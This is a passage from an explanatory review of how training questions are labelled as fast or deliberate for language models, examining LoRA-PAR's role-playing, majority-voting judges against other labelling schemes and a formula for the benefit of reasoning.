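# Labelling training questions as fast or deliberate by language-model role-play and voting

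## Fast and deliberate answers in language models

A language model can answer some questions by recall alone but has to work others out. *LoRA-PAR* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. "What are the top graph databases?" calls for a list of product names, which a model can produce at once if its training text contained them. In the other example, a speaker asks someone called Ram to repeat whatever he hears. Ram repeats three colours correctly, but when the speaker asks for his name, he answers "Ram". To explain the mistake, a model has to connect this last exchange with the initial instruction and notice that Ram should have repeated the question.

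A developer may want to sort training questions as fast or deliberate because reasoning uses tokens and time. A language model generates text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Roitman (2026) explains in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* that each token requires another pass through the network, so a long answer takes more time and computation. If a model writes several hundred tokens of working before it names a database, those tokens are usually wasted. Developers may also want to use different training methods for the two kinds of question, as Huang and colleagues do. Their model learns to answer the quick questions by copying given answers and the harder ones by trial and reward.

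Sorting labels each question as fast if the target model should answer it at once, or deliberate if the model should reason through it. The target model is the one that will learn from the labelled questions.

### What a model does when it reasons

In research on language models, "reasoning" has a narrow technical meaning. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka defines a reasoning model as one that works through a question step by step in an intermediate text, the reasoning trace, before it answers. Raschka warns against taking the word literally, as if the model reasoned like a person.

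In a simple word problem, a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls, and the model must find how many remain. A model that answers directly has to produce "18" as its first word. A model that reasons first writes that 4 times 12 is 48 and that 48 minus 30 is 18. When it then gives the final answer, it can use these intermediate results as it would any other text in its context.

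*HyperThink* (2026) expresses the difference in probability notation. Let *q* be the question, *c* the reasoning trace and *r* the response. Without thinking, the model draws its response from *p*(*r* | *q*). With thinking, it first draws a trace from *p*(*c* | *q*) and then a response from *p*(*r* | *c*, *q*), so the response depends on the trace as well as the question.

However, the response *r* can also contain steps. *HyperThink* points out that a model with thinking turned off may still write out a worked solution before it states the answer. "Fast" can therefore mean either an answer without a separate trace or an answer without any written steps. The ambiguity matters for LoRA-PAR because its target model, LLaMA2 7B, a small model from 2023, has no separate thinking mode and does any working in the response.

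### Hybrid reasoning models

Early reasoning models gave users no way to turn reasoning off. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, generally wrote at length even for simple prompts, according to Raschka. Developers then built hybrid models, which can either answer directly or reason first.

DeepSeek V4, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, is a current example. DeepSeek (2026) describes three modes: Non-think for "fast, intuitive responses", Think High for "deliberate logical analysis", and Think Max for reasoning at full capacity. The company suggests Non-think for routine tasks and low-risk decisions, and Think High for planning and complex problems. Raschka explains that DeepSeek first trained a specialist for each mode, with its own context limit and length penalty. It then distilled the specialists into one model by training that model to match their behaviour.

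The switch between modes is often simple. In Qwen3, a hybrid family from Alibaba, a pair of markers encloses the reasoning trace. To turn reasoning off, the software places an empty pair at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues as though the reasoning were already over. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) states that both modes use the same parameters and differ only in the prompt template. The model responds to the empty pair this way because it was trained to. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), Alibaba merged the two modes in its largest Qwen3 models by fine-tuning them on a mixture of examples with and without thinking, and the smaller models acquired both modes from the larger ones.

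Hybrid models separate their direct and thinking modes imperfectly. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) compared hybrid models in direct mode with a model trained only to follow instructions. The hybrid models' answers were longer and still contained words typical of a reasoning trace, such as those a model uses to check itself. The paper concludes that the direct mode is closer to a softened form of thinking than to a distinct way of answering. This gives developers who want short answers to easy questions a reason to train for them, which requires knowing which questions are easy.

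Some current models don't offer a choice between two modes. *HRBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for switching between modes, allows for an on-off switch, a small set of effort levels, or a cap on the number of reasoning tokens. DeepSeek's models have moved towards finer control. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running a later model, lists an effort setting from 1 to 100 alongside the switch. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* explains that thinking is always on in that model and that the effort level controls how much of it the model does. More effort generally improves accuracy, but Raschka notes that the gains level off and that a large reasoning budget can become uneconomical. A scheme with two labels therefore divides a graded quantity in two, and somebody has to choose the dividing point.

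### System 1 and System 2

LoRA-PAR calls its two groups of questions System 1 and System 2, after psychology's terms for two kinds of human thinking. Roitman traces the modern theory to work by Wason and Evans in the 1970s on a logic puzzle that most people get wrong. They proposed that a quick process picks the answer from surface features of the puzzle, and a slower one often justifies it afterwards. Stanovich and West later introduced the names System 1 and System 2, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised them. System 1 is usually described as fast, effortless, unconscious and able to handle many things in parallel; the standard example is recognising a face. System 2 is described as slow, effortful, conscious and sequential, as in long division.

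Psychologists dispute whether two such systems exist. Keren and Schul, in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), question the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. One of their objections, in Roitman's summary, is that the features said to define each system, such as speed, consciousness and effort, do not reliably occur together in experiments, so a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. If this is right, a quick answer does not show that the person answered without effort or awareness.

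Other critics dispute the division itself. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argue that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules. De Neys, in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, finds no solid basis for assuming that some responses can come only from deliberation. Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend the theory, first setting out critics' objections and then answering them.

A method for training language models does not need the psychology to be true. Huang and colleagues offer it as an analogy, and Roitman, who applies the same terms to software, disclaims any likeness to how the brain works. But Keren and Schul's objection still applies. Calling a question "System 2" suggests that its solution takes many steps, that it is hard, and that a model will do better on it by reasoning first. These properties may not always occur together in models, just as speed and effort do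 not in people. For example, a model that has seen a long problem many times in training may answer it correctly at once.

The terms have no settled meaning in AI either. Roitman classifies every large language model as System 2, because it generates text token by token, and reserves System 1 for small models that return a decision in one or a few passes. Huang and colleagues instead use the terms to classify the questions that a single model has to answer.

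### How the two groups are trained

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on questions paired with answers. The developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each successive token of the given answer more probable. The model learns to write similar answers, so it becomes brief if the training answers are short and writes out worked solutions if they include them.

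Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at questions, making successful attempts more likely in future. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the results, and Raschka describes the usual reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. DeepSeek-R1's developers rewarded correct final answers and the use of the right format, but not the content of the trace. The model still learned to write out intermediate steps, backtrack and correct itself.

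Huang and colleagues use a form of RL called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same question several times, and GRPO scores each attempt against the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none differs from the average in correctness, so the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. The results of RL therefore depend on which questions are chosen, which makes labels of some practical use.

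Huang and colleagues apply SFT to the questions with fast labels and then RL to those with deliberate labels. They argue that copying answers suits quick questions and gives the model knowledge it can use when RL trains multi-step reasoning. The pairing is plausible, but it is a design choice. Qwen3's developers used SFT both to teach reasoning, from long worked solutions, and to teach the model when to leave reasoning out. With Huang and colleagues' pairing, a hard question wrongly labelled fast trains the model to state an answer it cannot yet work out, and an easy question wrongly labelled deliberate uses up RL attempts on a question the model can already answer.

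LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, reduces the computing resources needed for either kind of training. Much of a language model consists of large matrices of weights, and full fine-tuning changes all of them. LoRA keeps each original matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two small matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA* and training changes only *B* and *A*. A square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a common size in LLaMA2 7B, holds about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 weights, or about 0.4 percent as many. LoRA-PAR assigns partly different sets of these added weights to the two groups of questions.

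### Who assigns the labels

A training set may hold many thousands of questions, and paying people to label them is slow and expensive. Developers increasingly give this work to a language model, which acts as a judge. According to the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a judge receives the item to assess, the criteria, the form of the assessment (one item alone, a pair, or a whole list) and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a result such as a score, a ranking or a category, often with an explanation. A developer can use one judge or combine several, though using several costs more.

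Judges are cheap and work at scale, and a developer can change their criteria by rewriting a prompt. Li and colleagues also list weaknesses: the wording of the prompt can shift the verdict, judges may carry over biases from their training text, and verdicts can contradict one another, as when a judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C.

The judges in the survey mostly assess finished work, such as a summary or a translation. A judge that sorts questions instead has to predict what kind of answer a question calls for. In LoRA-PAR, it does this while playing the part of the target model, without seeing any text that model has written.

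Huang and colleagues compare ways of sorting questions on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems like the one about the baker. Cobbe and colleagues published it in 2021. Each problem has a single numerical answer, so a program can mark it. The test set contains 1,319 problems, so one percentage point is about 13 problems. The collection is now easy for strong models. DeepSeek's results table for V4 lists scores between 90.8 and 92.6 percent. LLaMA2 7B solved only about a quarter of the problems after Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it.

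A strong model used as a judge may mislabel questions for the target model, because a problem that is trivial for the judge may be one that the target cannot solve, or can solve only by writing out every step. The judge's labels may still be a good guide, and getting them takes far less compute than running the target model many times on every question. A developer therefore needs to know when labels from other models are reliable enough to train on.

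## How language models are used to label questions

LoRA-PAR (Huang et al., Findings of EMNLP, November 2025) uses several strong language models to label every training question and keeps the majority label. Other developers have given the labelling models different instructions and different material to read.

### The role-play prompt

Huang and colleagues show each judge a question together with its answer. They prompt the judge to act as LLaMA2 7B, "concise, efficient, and reasoning step by step like it would". A question belongs to System 1 if it needs only immediate recall, straightforward reading comprehension or simple inferences, and to System 2 if it needs multi-step logical reasoning, chained information or complex inference. The prompt ends with one example of each. The graph-database question includes its answer, a list of five products, but the exchange between Ram and the speaker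 has no answer. The judge then picks one of the two labels.

This description of LLaMA2 7B covers only style and does not list which problems the model fails. Any other information a judge uses about LLaMA2 7B has to come from the judge's own training.

A judge that is shown the answer does not have to solve the question, so gaps in its knowledge matter less. But the answer can also reveal how much work the question takes. GSM8K's reference answers are worked solutions that end in a number, so a judge given the whole solution can count the steps. Huang and colleagues do not specify whether their judges were given the whole solution or only the number, but LLaMA2 7B gets neither when it has to answer.

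### Five votes on one question

*OThink-R1* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a GSM8K question in which Martha has 68 apples, Tim has 30 fewer than Martha, and Harry has half as many as Tim. Harry therefore has (68 − 30) / 2 = 19 apples.

Suppose that five judges label this question. The votes below are invented, and so are the reasons, which LoRA-PAR's prompt does not request.

| Judge | Reason | Label |
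|---|---|---|
| A | Two small calculations amount to a simple inference | Fast |
| B | The solver must find Tim's number before Harry's | Deliberate |
| C | The solution has more than one step | Deliberate |
| D | LLaMA2 7B has met many problems of this form | Fast |
| E | LLaMA2 7B would go wrong without writing out the steps | Deliberate |

Each judge labels the question without access to the others' labels. Judge *i*'s vote, *x*ᵢ, is 1 for deliberate and 0 for fast. With *n* judges, the question gets a deliberate label when the sum of the *x*ᵢ exceeds *n*/2. Huang and colleagues use three or five judges, and an odd number rules out ties. For the apple question, the sum is 3, which exceeds 2.5, so the label is deliberate.

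A smaller panel might have decided differently. Of the ten possible three-judge panels from these five, the three that include both A and D would label the question fast. The final label also does not record the margin, so a three-to-two split looks the same in training as a unanimous vote.

The judges in this example disagree for two reasons. A and C interpret the criteria differently because the prompt does not make clear whether two easy steps count as a "simple inference" or "multi-step" reasoning. D and E make different predictions about LLaMA2 7B, which a developer could check by running the model. The vote treats both disagreements alike. A clearer prompt might resolve the dispute between A and C, but a larger panel would only add opinions about the same unclear criteria.

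### What the labels control

Huang and colleagues label the questions once and reuse the labelled pool across their experiments. The label determines whether a question is used for SFT or RL. The apple question is labelled deliberate, so it is used for RL, where the model attempts it eight times and earns most of its reward for reaching 19.

The labels also influence which LoRA weights each stage trains. Huang and colleagues take 100 fast and 100 deliberate questions and estimate how important every added weight is to each group. For a weight *φ*, the importance is

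*I*(*φ*) = |*gφ* − ½*Fφ*²|

where *g* is the gradient of the loss (how fast the model's error on the answer changes as *φ* changes) and *F* is the average of the squared gradients over individual examples. The formula approximates how much the error would change without that weight. For each group, they rank the weights and keep the top ones that together account for a chosen share of total importance. At a share of 90 percent, they keep about 40 percent of the added weights.

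SFT then trains the weights that matter only for fast questions, and RL trains those that matter only for deliberate ones. Many weights matter for both, and two settings control what fraction of these shared weights each stage may change. In the main experiments, both stages train all of them.

A wrong label sends a question to the wrong kind of training and, if the question is among the 200 used to measure importance, also slightly distorts the choice of weights.

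### The reasons for role-play and voting

Huang and colleagues argue that strong models can approximate how the target model would perceive a question because their training is broader. The prompt is meant to stop a judge such as DeepSeek-R1 from labelling questions by its own standards.

It is less clear whether the judge should predict if LLaMA2 7B needs to write out steps to get the right answer, or which label LLaMA2 7B would choose if given the same two criteria. Huang and colleagues write about imitating the target's "decision boundary" and about how LLaMA2 7B would tell the two kinds of question apart, which suggests that they mean its choice of label. But a small model may be bad at predicting which questions it can answer correctly without writing out steps. If LLaMA2 7B wrongly labels a question as simple, a judge that imitates it perfectly will make the same mistake.

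Huang and colleagues favour voting because any single judge may be error-prone or biased. Judges with different architectures and training histories will sometimes disagree, and they expect the majority to be more reliable than any one judge. They acknowledge that using several judges takes more computation and requires the developer to have access to strong, diverse models. For 10,000 questions, five judges have to produce 50,000 labels.

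Huang and colleagues conclude that role-play reduces misclassification and that voting offsets individual biases. They do not test this directly by comparing the labels with correct ones. Their indirect evidence is that LLaMA2 7B scored highest on GSM8K after training with labels from five role-playing judges.

### What the LoRA-PAR paper leaves out

Huang and colleagues name only two judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ, which leaves at least three of the five panel members unnamed. The case for voting depends on diverse judges, so readers need to know whether the others are independent models or closely related to these two.

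The paper links to a code repository but does not itself report how many questions received each label, how often the judges agreed, or how many labels depended on a single vote. It also does not compare the labels with human labels or with LLaMA2 7B's own performance on the labelled questions. Training would have provided some of the data for the comparison with LLaMA2 7B, because the model attempts each deliberate question eight times during RL. A question that it solves on all eight attempts at the start of RL may be mislabelled.

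The experiment on a second target model, Qwen-2.5-7B, also did not use voting. DeepSeek-R1 alone labelled the questions while acting as Qwen-2.5-7B, so the results are not evidence for voting, though they may support other parts of LoRA-PAR.

### Judges that read only the question

Several other projects don't tell their judges which model to imitate. *AdaCoT* (Lou, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses one internal ByteDance model with 15 billion parameters. It receives the assistant's system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's last question, but no answer. It classifies whether the question requires in-depth thinking from the perspective of an unspecified AI assistant.

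The principles for this decision are much longer than LoRA-PAR's. They list ten signs that a question needs in-depth thinking, including multi-step reasoning, specialised knowledge, creative thinking and several reasonable paths to an answer. They also list ten signs that it does not, such as direct recall, a definite answer and a single obvious path. The principles cover requests that LoRA-PAR's criteria barely address, such as creative writing. But the signs can conflict, and the prompt has no rule for weighing them against each other. The apple question, for example, takes two steps but has a definite answer and an obvious path.

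Lou and colleagues argue, with good reason, that a judge is useful because it is hard to know how much worse an answer would have been without reasoning, particularly when its quality is a matter of taste. A program can check a count of apples, for example, but not the quality of a poem. They also describe automated labels as more consistent and scalable than manual ones, but publish no comparison.

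To test the trained model, the researchers labelled 1,000 everyday prompts in the same way and then had people verify the labels. The paper does not report how many labels those people changed, which would have been a direct estimate of the judge's error rate. After SFT, the trained model's choices matched the verified labels on 79.5 percent of the prompts. This figure measures how well the model learned to choose between the modes, and is only weak evidence of the judge's accuracy.

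*AdaCoT* uses the labels only as a starting point, then applies separate penalties during RL for leaving out reasoning and for using it unnecessarily. Lou and colleagues kept the labels fixed and varied the size of these penalties, producing models that reasoned on anywhere from 43 to 68 percent of benchmark questions. They also note that the best policy depends on the base model and needs recalibration for a new one, a dependence that labels can't reflect if they ignore the target model.

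*KAT-V1* (Zhan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a 40-billion-parameter model from the Chinese technology company Kuaishou. For its first training stage, strong language models tagged each question's difficulty and domain. The developers then sorted the questions by complexity and by whether they had verifiable answers. Verifiability matters to developers who want to keep only reasoning traces that pass a check, but it has little to do with whether a model needs to reason. Sorting this way could put a difficult question about how to settle a family dispute in the fast group because it has no checkable answer.

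For the next stage, Zhan and colleagues chose a mode for each question by majority vote over several model outputs. They do not specify whether these came from different models or from repeated runs of one, which would tend to make the same mistakes. They gave 1 percent of questions a random mode to show the model more varied cases. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a justification for each chosen mode, and the target model learned to produce a similar analysis before answering. Because DeepSeek-V3 wrote the justifications after the modes were chosen, they did not test whether the vote was right.

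Scores offer finer control than a direct choice between two labels, because a developer can move the cutoff between labels without running the models again. *Pangu Embedded* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) used language models to rate mathematical questions from 1 to 5 on two scales, one for the amount of calculation and the other mainly for the number of reasoning steps. A question is easy if it scores 1 or 2 on both scales and hard otherwise, so only 4 of the 25 possible pairs of scores count as easy. The apple question might score 1 for calculation and 2 for reasoning, which would make it easy, even though three of the five invented LoRA-PAR judges labelled it deliberate.

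*Pangu Embedded* also includes a partial safeguard. Its training data contain only correct answers. For questions labelled easy, these usually come from a model that is good at brief answers. If that model never answers an "easy" question correctly, the question yields no fast example. The brief answers may still include a short chain of steps.

### Labels that use attempts or reasoning traces

*Omni-AutoThink* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses several models, which it calls teachers, but they try to solve each question rather than give opinions about it. Three models each attempt every question eight times: the target, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which handles text, sound and images; a stronger specialist model without special training in reasoning; and a specialist reasoning model.

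The results place the question on one of five levels, of which the lower two count as easy and the upper three as hard. A question is easy if the target solves it more than six times, or if the target solves it more than three times and the stronger specialist more than six. These labels are measured and involve no role-play. The thresholds leave gaps. For example, a question that the target solves exactly three times and both other models solve every time fits none of the five levels. The third level is also a doubtful sign that a question needs deliberation, because it contains questions that the target mostly fails but that the specialist solves every time without special training in reasoning. The target may lack the knowledge to solve some of these, and longer reasoning would not necessarily supply it.

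Yang and colleagues also found a problem that affects labels of every kind. In a preliminary experiment, the model stopped reasoning altogether when they used RL to reward it for following fixed easy and hard labels. One explanation they offer is that the labels became invalid as the model improved. LoRA-PAR could have the same problem, because its judges label the questions before SFT, but the deliberate labels are used only after SFT has changed the model.

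Zhang and colleagues run a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model of the same size on each question. If only the reasoning model succeeds, they keep its full trace as a deliberate example. If both succeed, they use OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the trace as essential or redundant. They keep essential traces and delete redundant ones, which leaves fast examples.

More than ten senior researchers studied 200 traces to inform GPT-4o's instructions, 100 from questions that only the reasoning model solved and 100 from questions that only the other model solved. Essential traces picked out the key words, cleared up possible misunderstandings and covered every condition in the question. Redundant traces contained repeated searches for other solutions, rechecks of every step, or concerns about assumptions that the question gave no reason to make.

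Zhang and colleagues' paper uses the apple question as an example of redundant reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 818 tokens about it and, after finding the answer, considered a diagram and a set of equations. The question may still need some steps, since a wasteful trace can contain two necessary calculations. GPT-4o judged only one trace, and another run of the 7-billion-parameter model might produce a shorter one with nothing to remove.

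GPT-4o's verdict depended heavily on the kind of question. With the 7-billion-parameter models, it called the trace redundant for 1,734 of the 5,223 GSM8K questions that both models solved, or 33 percent. The figure for another collection of arithmetic problems was 35 percent. For OpenBookQA, a collection of multiple-choice science questions, it was 2,845 of 3,020, or 94 percent, and for CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, it was 92 percent. A crude rule that labelled arithmetic deliberate and everything else fast would have matched most of GPT-4o's decisions.

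The judge made the smaller model somewhat more accurate on GSM8K but also lengthened its responses. When Zhang and colleagues left the judge out and treated every question that both models solved as fast, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 84.2 percent and the average response shortened from 488 tokens to 279.

These projects differ widely in how many training questions they treat as deliberate:

| Source | Training data | Share labelled deliberate |
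|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GSM8K and other collections | Not reported |
| Lou and colleagues | Mixed subjects, SFT | About 67% |
| Lou and colleagues | Mixed subjects, RL | About 40% |
| Zhan and colleagues | First stage, 10 million examples | 34.8% (65.2% fast) |
| Zhan and colleagues | Second stage, 3.5 million examples | About 67% |
| *Pangu Embedded* | Mathematics | About 50%, after balancing |
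| Yang and colleagues | Text, sound and images | 50%, by design |
| Zhang and colleagues | GSM8K, 7-billion-parameter model | About 68% |
| Zhang and colleagues | CommonsenseQA, 7-billion-parameter model | About 25% |

The shares depend on the questions, the rule and the developer's wish for a balanced set, so they can't be used to estimate the missing figure for LoRA-PAR. That figure affects the interpretation of LoRA-PAR's results. For example, if the judges labelled nearly all of GSM8K deliberate, SFT would have had few questions to learn from, however accurate the labels were.

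### The argument for role-play and voting

Huang and colleagues do not set out a formal argument, but their method depends on five premises:

1. **A judge can read the need for deliberation from the question.** The text, in LoRA-PAR together with the answer, contains enough information to choose a label before anyone runs the target model.
2. **A judge can decide as the target model would.** An instruction to act as LLaMA2 7B makes a stronger model apply the weaker model's limits instead of its own.
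3. **Agreement indicates correctness.** When most judges choose the same label, that label is more likely to be right.
4. **Voting cancels individual errors.** The judges make different mistakes, so the majority outvotes a judge that is wrong about a particular question.
5. **More accurate labels give a better trained model.** Sending each question to the right kind of training improves the target model enough to justify the cost of labelling.

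Voting can't compensate if either of the first two premises is false. If the question does not show whether LLaMA2 7B needs to reason, or if every judge overestimates LLaMA2 7B in the same way, five judges can agree on the wrong label, and their agreement would make it look more trustworthy than it is.

The alternatives avoid some of these premises but have their own drawbacks. Lou and colleagues and *Pangu Embedded* don't use role-play, but their labels describe how demanding a question is in general, not what a particular model needs. Yang and colleagues replace the judge's prediction with the target model's own attempts, which requires running three models eight times on every question and a way to mark the answers. Zhang and colleagues still use a judge, but only after two models have answered the question and one has produced a trace for the judge to read.

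## What it means for a question to need deliberation

Under LoRA-PAR's criteria, judges look for multi-step reasoning and complex inference. But the developer needs to know whether the target model would answer better if it reasoned first. A question can have many steps and still be easy for a particular model, and a hard question may stay hard however long the model reasons. If judges confuse the number of steps or the difficulty of a question with the benefit of reasoning, they can agree on a label that misleads the developer.

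### Step count, difficulty and benefit

Step count is the number of inference steps a solution needs, so a question with several solutions can have several step counts. For example, a solver can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by doing 99 additions, or by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result.

Difficulty is the probability that a given solver fails a question. It depends on the solver and on how the solver answers. For example, a model may usually fail a question when it answers immediately but usually succeed when it writes out its working.

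The benefit of deliberation is the gain in accuracy from reasoning first. For a question *q* and a model *M*, it is

*B*(*q*, *M*) = *P*(correct with reasoning) − *P*(correct without reasoning)

*B* lies between −1 and 1 and is negative if reasoning makes the model less accurate. For a hybrid model, the two probabilities come from its thinking and non-thinking modes. LLaMA2 7B has no thinking mode, so a developer would have to compare a prompt that asks for only the answer with one that asks for the steps first. The wording of those prompts will affect *B*.

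*B* equals the difficulty without reasoning minus the difficulty with it, so it cannot exceed the difficulty without reasoning. If a model fails 5 percent of its direct attempts, reasoning can raise its accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. A fast label is therefore safe for a question that the model usually answers correctly without reasoning. A hard question does not always warrant a deliberate label, because a model that fails every direct attempt may gain a great deal from reasoning or nothing at all.

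### Weighing the benefit against the cost

A question should get a deliberate label if *B*(*q*, *M*) > *λT*, where *T* is the number of extra tokens and *λ* is the accuracy that the developer would give up to save one token. Multiplying by *λ* converts the tokens into units of accuracy, so they can be compared with *B*.

Suppose a developer would accept up to 1,000 extra tokens per question to gain 10 percentage points. Then *λ* is 0.0001, and a 400-token trace has to add more than 4 points to be worthwhile. Another developer with impatient users or a tight budget might set *λ* ten times higher and label many of the same questions fast. A judge can't infer *λ* from the question, and LoRA-PAR's prompt does not supply it.

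Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models*, give a more general version of the rule. For each question, the model should choose the mode *m* with the highest expected utility:

*m*\*(*q*) = argmax over *m* of E[*U*(*q*, *a*)], with the answer *a* drawn from *p*(*a* | *q*, *m*)

Here *U* measures how good the answer is. If *U* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected utility of each mode is its probability of being correct, and the difference between the modes is *B*. Subtracting *λ* from *U* for each token gives the rule above.

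During training, Jiang and colleagues add a margin *δ* to the average reward of the direct mode, so the thinking mode wins only if its average reward is higher by more than *δ*. With rewards of 1 and 0, the estimated *B* must exceed *δ*. Their formula has no term for tokens, so the margin is the same for a reasoning trace of 100 tokens as for one of 5,000. When they test the trained model's choice of mode, they also treat near-ties as a win for the mode with the shorter response.

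Expected utility also applies to questions without a single correct answer. Jiang and colleagues score responses to these questions with a reward model, which is trained to rate answers, so the comparison is only as reliable as those ratings.

### Some hard cases

The figures below are invented. They describe a hypothetical small model and a developer who sets *λ* at 0.0001.

| Question | Steps | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | *B* | Extra tokens | Cost | Label |
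|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, usual prices | 2 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 300 | 0.03 | Fast |
| Bat and ball, new prices | 2 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 300 | 0.03 | Deliberate |
| Obscure date | 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 600 | 0.06 | Fast |
| Sum of twenty numbers | 19 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 400 | 0.04 | Deliberate |
| Ram's mistake | 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 200 | 0.02 | Deliberate |

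In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though many people answer 10. The puzzle is well known enough that a model may have memorised the answer. Changing the prices makes that answer wrong, so the model has to work out the right one. The solution still has the same two steps, so step count can't explain why *B* rises from 0.02 to 0.55 with the new prices.

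The question about an obscure date might be about the birthday of a minor eighteenth-century official. It is the hardest question in the table, though answering it takes only one act of recall. Reasoning hardly helps, because it can't supply a fact the model never learned. A judge looking for difficult questions might well label it deliberate.

*B* is close to zero for both the date and the familiar puzzle, but the model nearly always gets the puzzle right and the date wrong. SFT could teach the model the date, but the model has little left to learn from the puzzle. RL would achieve almost nothing with the date, because nearly every attempt would fail. A developer who measures *B* should therefore keep the two probabilities as well as their difference.

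Each addition in the long sum is routine, and a person would call the question tedious rather than hard. The small model gets the total right only if it writes down a running total instead of answering at once, so counting steps correctly labels the question as deliberate. For a stronger model that can add the numbers directly, or one with a calculator, writing out the same nineteen steps could barely help.

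LoRA-PAR uses the exchange with Ram as its example of a System 2 question, although answering it doesn't take a long chain of steps. Reasoning helps if the model tends to overlook the initial instruction to repeat everything when it answers at once. The model in the table does tend to overlook it, so the deliberate label is right. If the model already explained the mistake correctly 99 percent of the time when answering at once, *B* could be at most 0.01 and the label should be fast. Huang and colleagues may have chosen the right label for LLaMA2 7B, but a judge that follows their example could start to label trick questions deliberate whether or not reasoning helps the target model answer them.

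### Evidence that the three properties come apart

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulations. An expert had labelled each question by the number of reasoning steps it needed. Easy questions needed one step to extract the answer, medium ones needed several clauses or a calculation, and hard ones drew on several regulations or needed complex arithmetic. Only three of the twelve models became less accurate from easy to medium to hard, the pattern expected if more steps made questions harder.

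The reversal was largest for LLaMA-3.3-70B, which answered 79.4 percent of the easy questions correctly and 90.6 percent of the hard ones. Pall suggests that the hard questions have explicit cues, while many medium ones depend on a single subtle clause. With only 64 hard questions, chance can move a model's score by several points, so some of the nine irregular patterns may be noise. But average accuracy across all twelve models was about 80 percent at each of the three levels, so step count had almost no relation to difficulty.

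Difficulty can also be a poor guide to the benefit of reasoning. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested three models with and without reasoning on seven collections of questions, including GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 16 to 26 points, but each model still got wrong roughly a third of the questions it had failed when answering directly. If a developer labelled every failed question as deliberate, the model would often reason and still answer wrongly.

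Reasoning also hurt accuracy on some questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues calculated the accuracy of an ideal policy that keeps every correct direct answer and uses reasoning for the rest. It scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher than always reasoning, so on 4 to 5 percent of questions the direct answer was right and the reasoned one was wrong. Some of these losses may be due to chance, since the models choose their words partly at random and a second run might have produced different answers.

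Reasoning before answering can slightly lower a model's average score in emotion recognition. In *MER-R1*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in video clips from their faces, voices and words. After ordinary SFT and RL, the model averaged 71.1 out of 100 over nine datasets when it answered at once and 70.5 when it reasoned first. It named fewer emotions after reasoning, which removed some wrong ones but also some correct ones. The task was not easy for the model, which averaged about 58 on the five emotion datasets in either mode.

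Han and colleagues then changed the rewards to preserve the strengths of both kinds of answer, and reasoned answers went from scoring slightly lower than direct ones to scoring slightly higher, at 73.1 against 72.6. The differences are small, and the averages may hide larger effects on individual clips. But the clips were the same and the result reversed because the model had changed, so a label that was correct before training could be wrong afterwards.

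How hard a question is for people is also separate from whether a model needs to deliberate on it. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 99 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, which rates 33 of them Easy, 33 Medium and 33 Hard. Each model wrote one program per problem in each of seven languages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all but two of the 693 tasks, or 99.7 percent. Even if both failures were on Hard problems, it solved 99 percent of those. The prompt told the models to think step by step, so the result does not show whether Astra needs to reason about these problems, but it does show that a Hard rating no longer predicts failure for a strong model. A judge that relied on such ratings would be labelling problems by how hard they are for people.

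### Labels from the target model's own answers

A developer can avoid much of this confusion by running the target model and using the results to label each question. Three projects have done this, and each measures something slightly different from *B*.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *DynamicMind*, use three prompts to put a model in a fast, normal or slow mode. The fast prompt asks for an immediate answer, the normal one gives minimal instructions, and the slow one asks the model to break the problem down and check its steps. The researchers ran the model ten times in each mode on every one of about 39,000 training questions, which makes over a million responses. They then calculated a score called thinking density for each mode:

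thinking density = accuracy / (average number of tokens)^*α*

When *α* is 1, this is the accuracy per token. The mode with the highest density becomes the question's label, and a small model called the Mind Router learns to predict the label for new questions.

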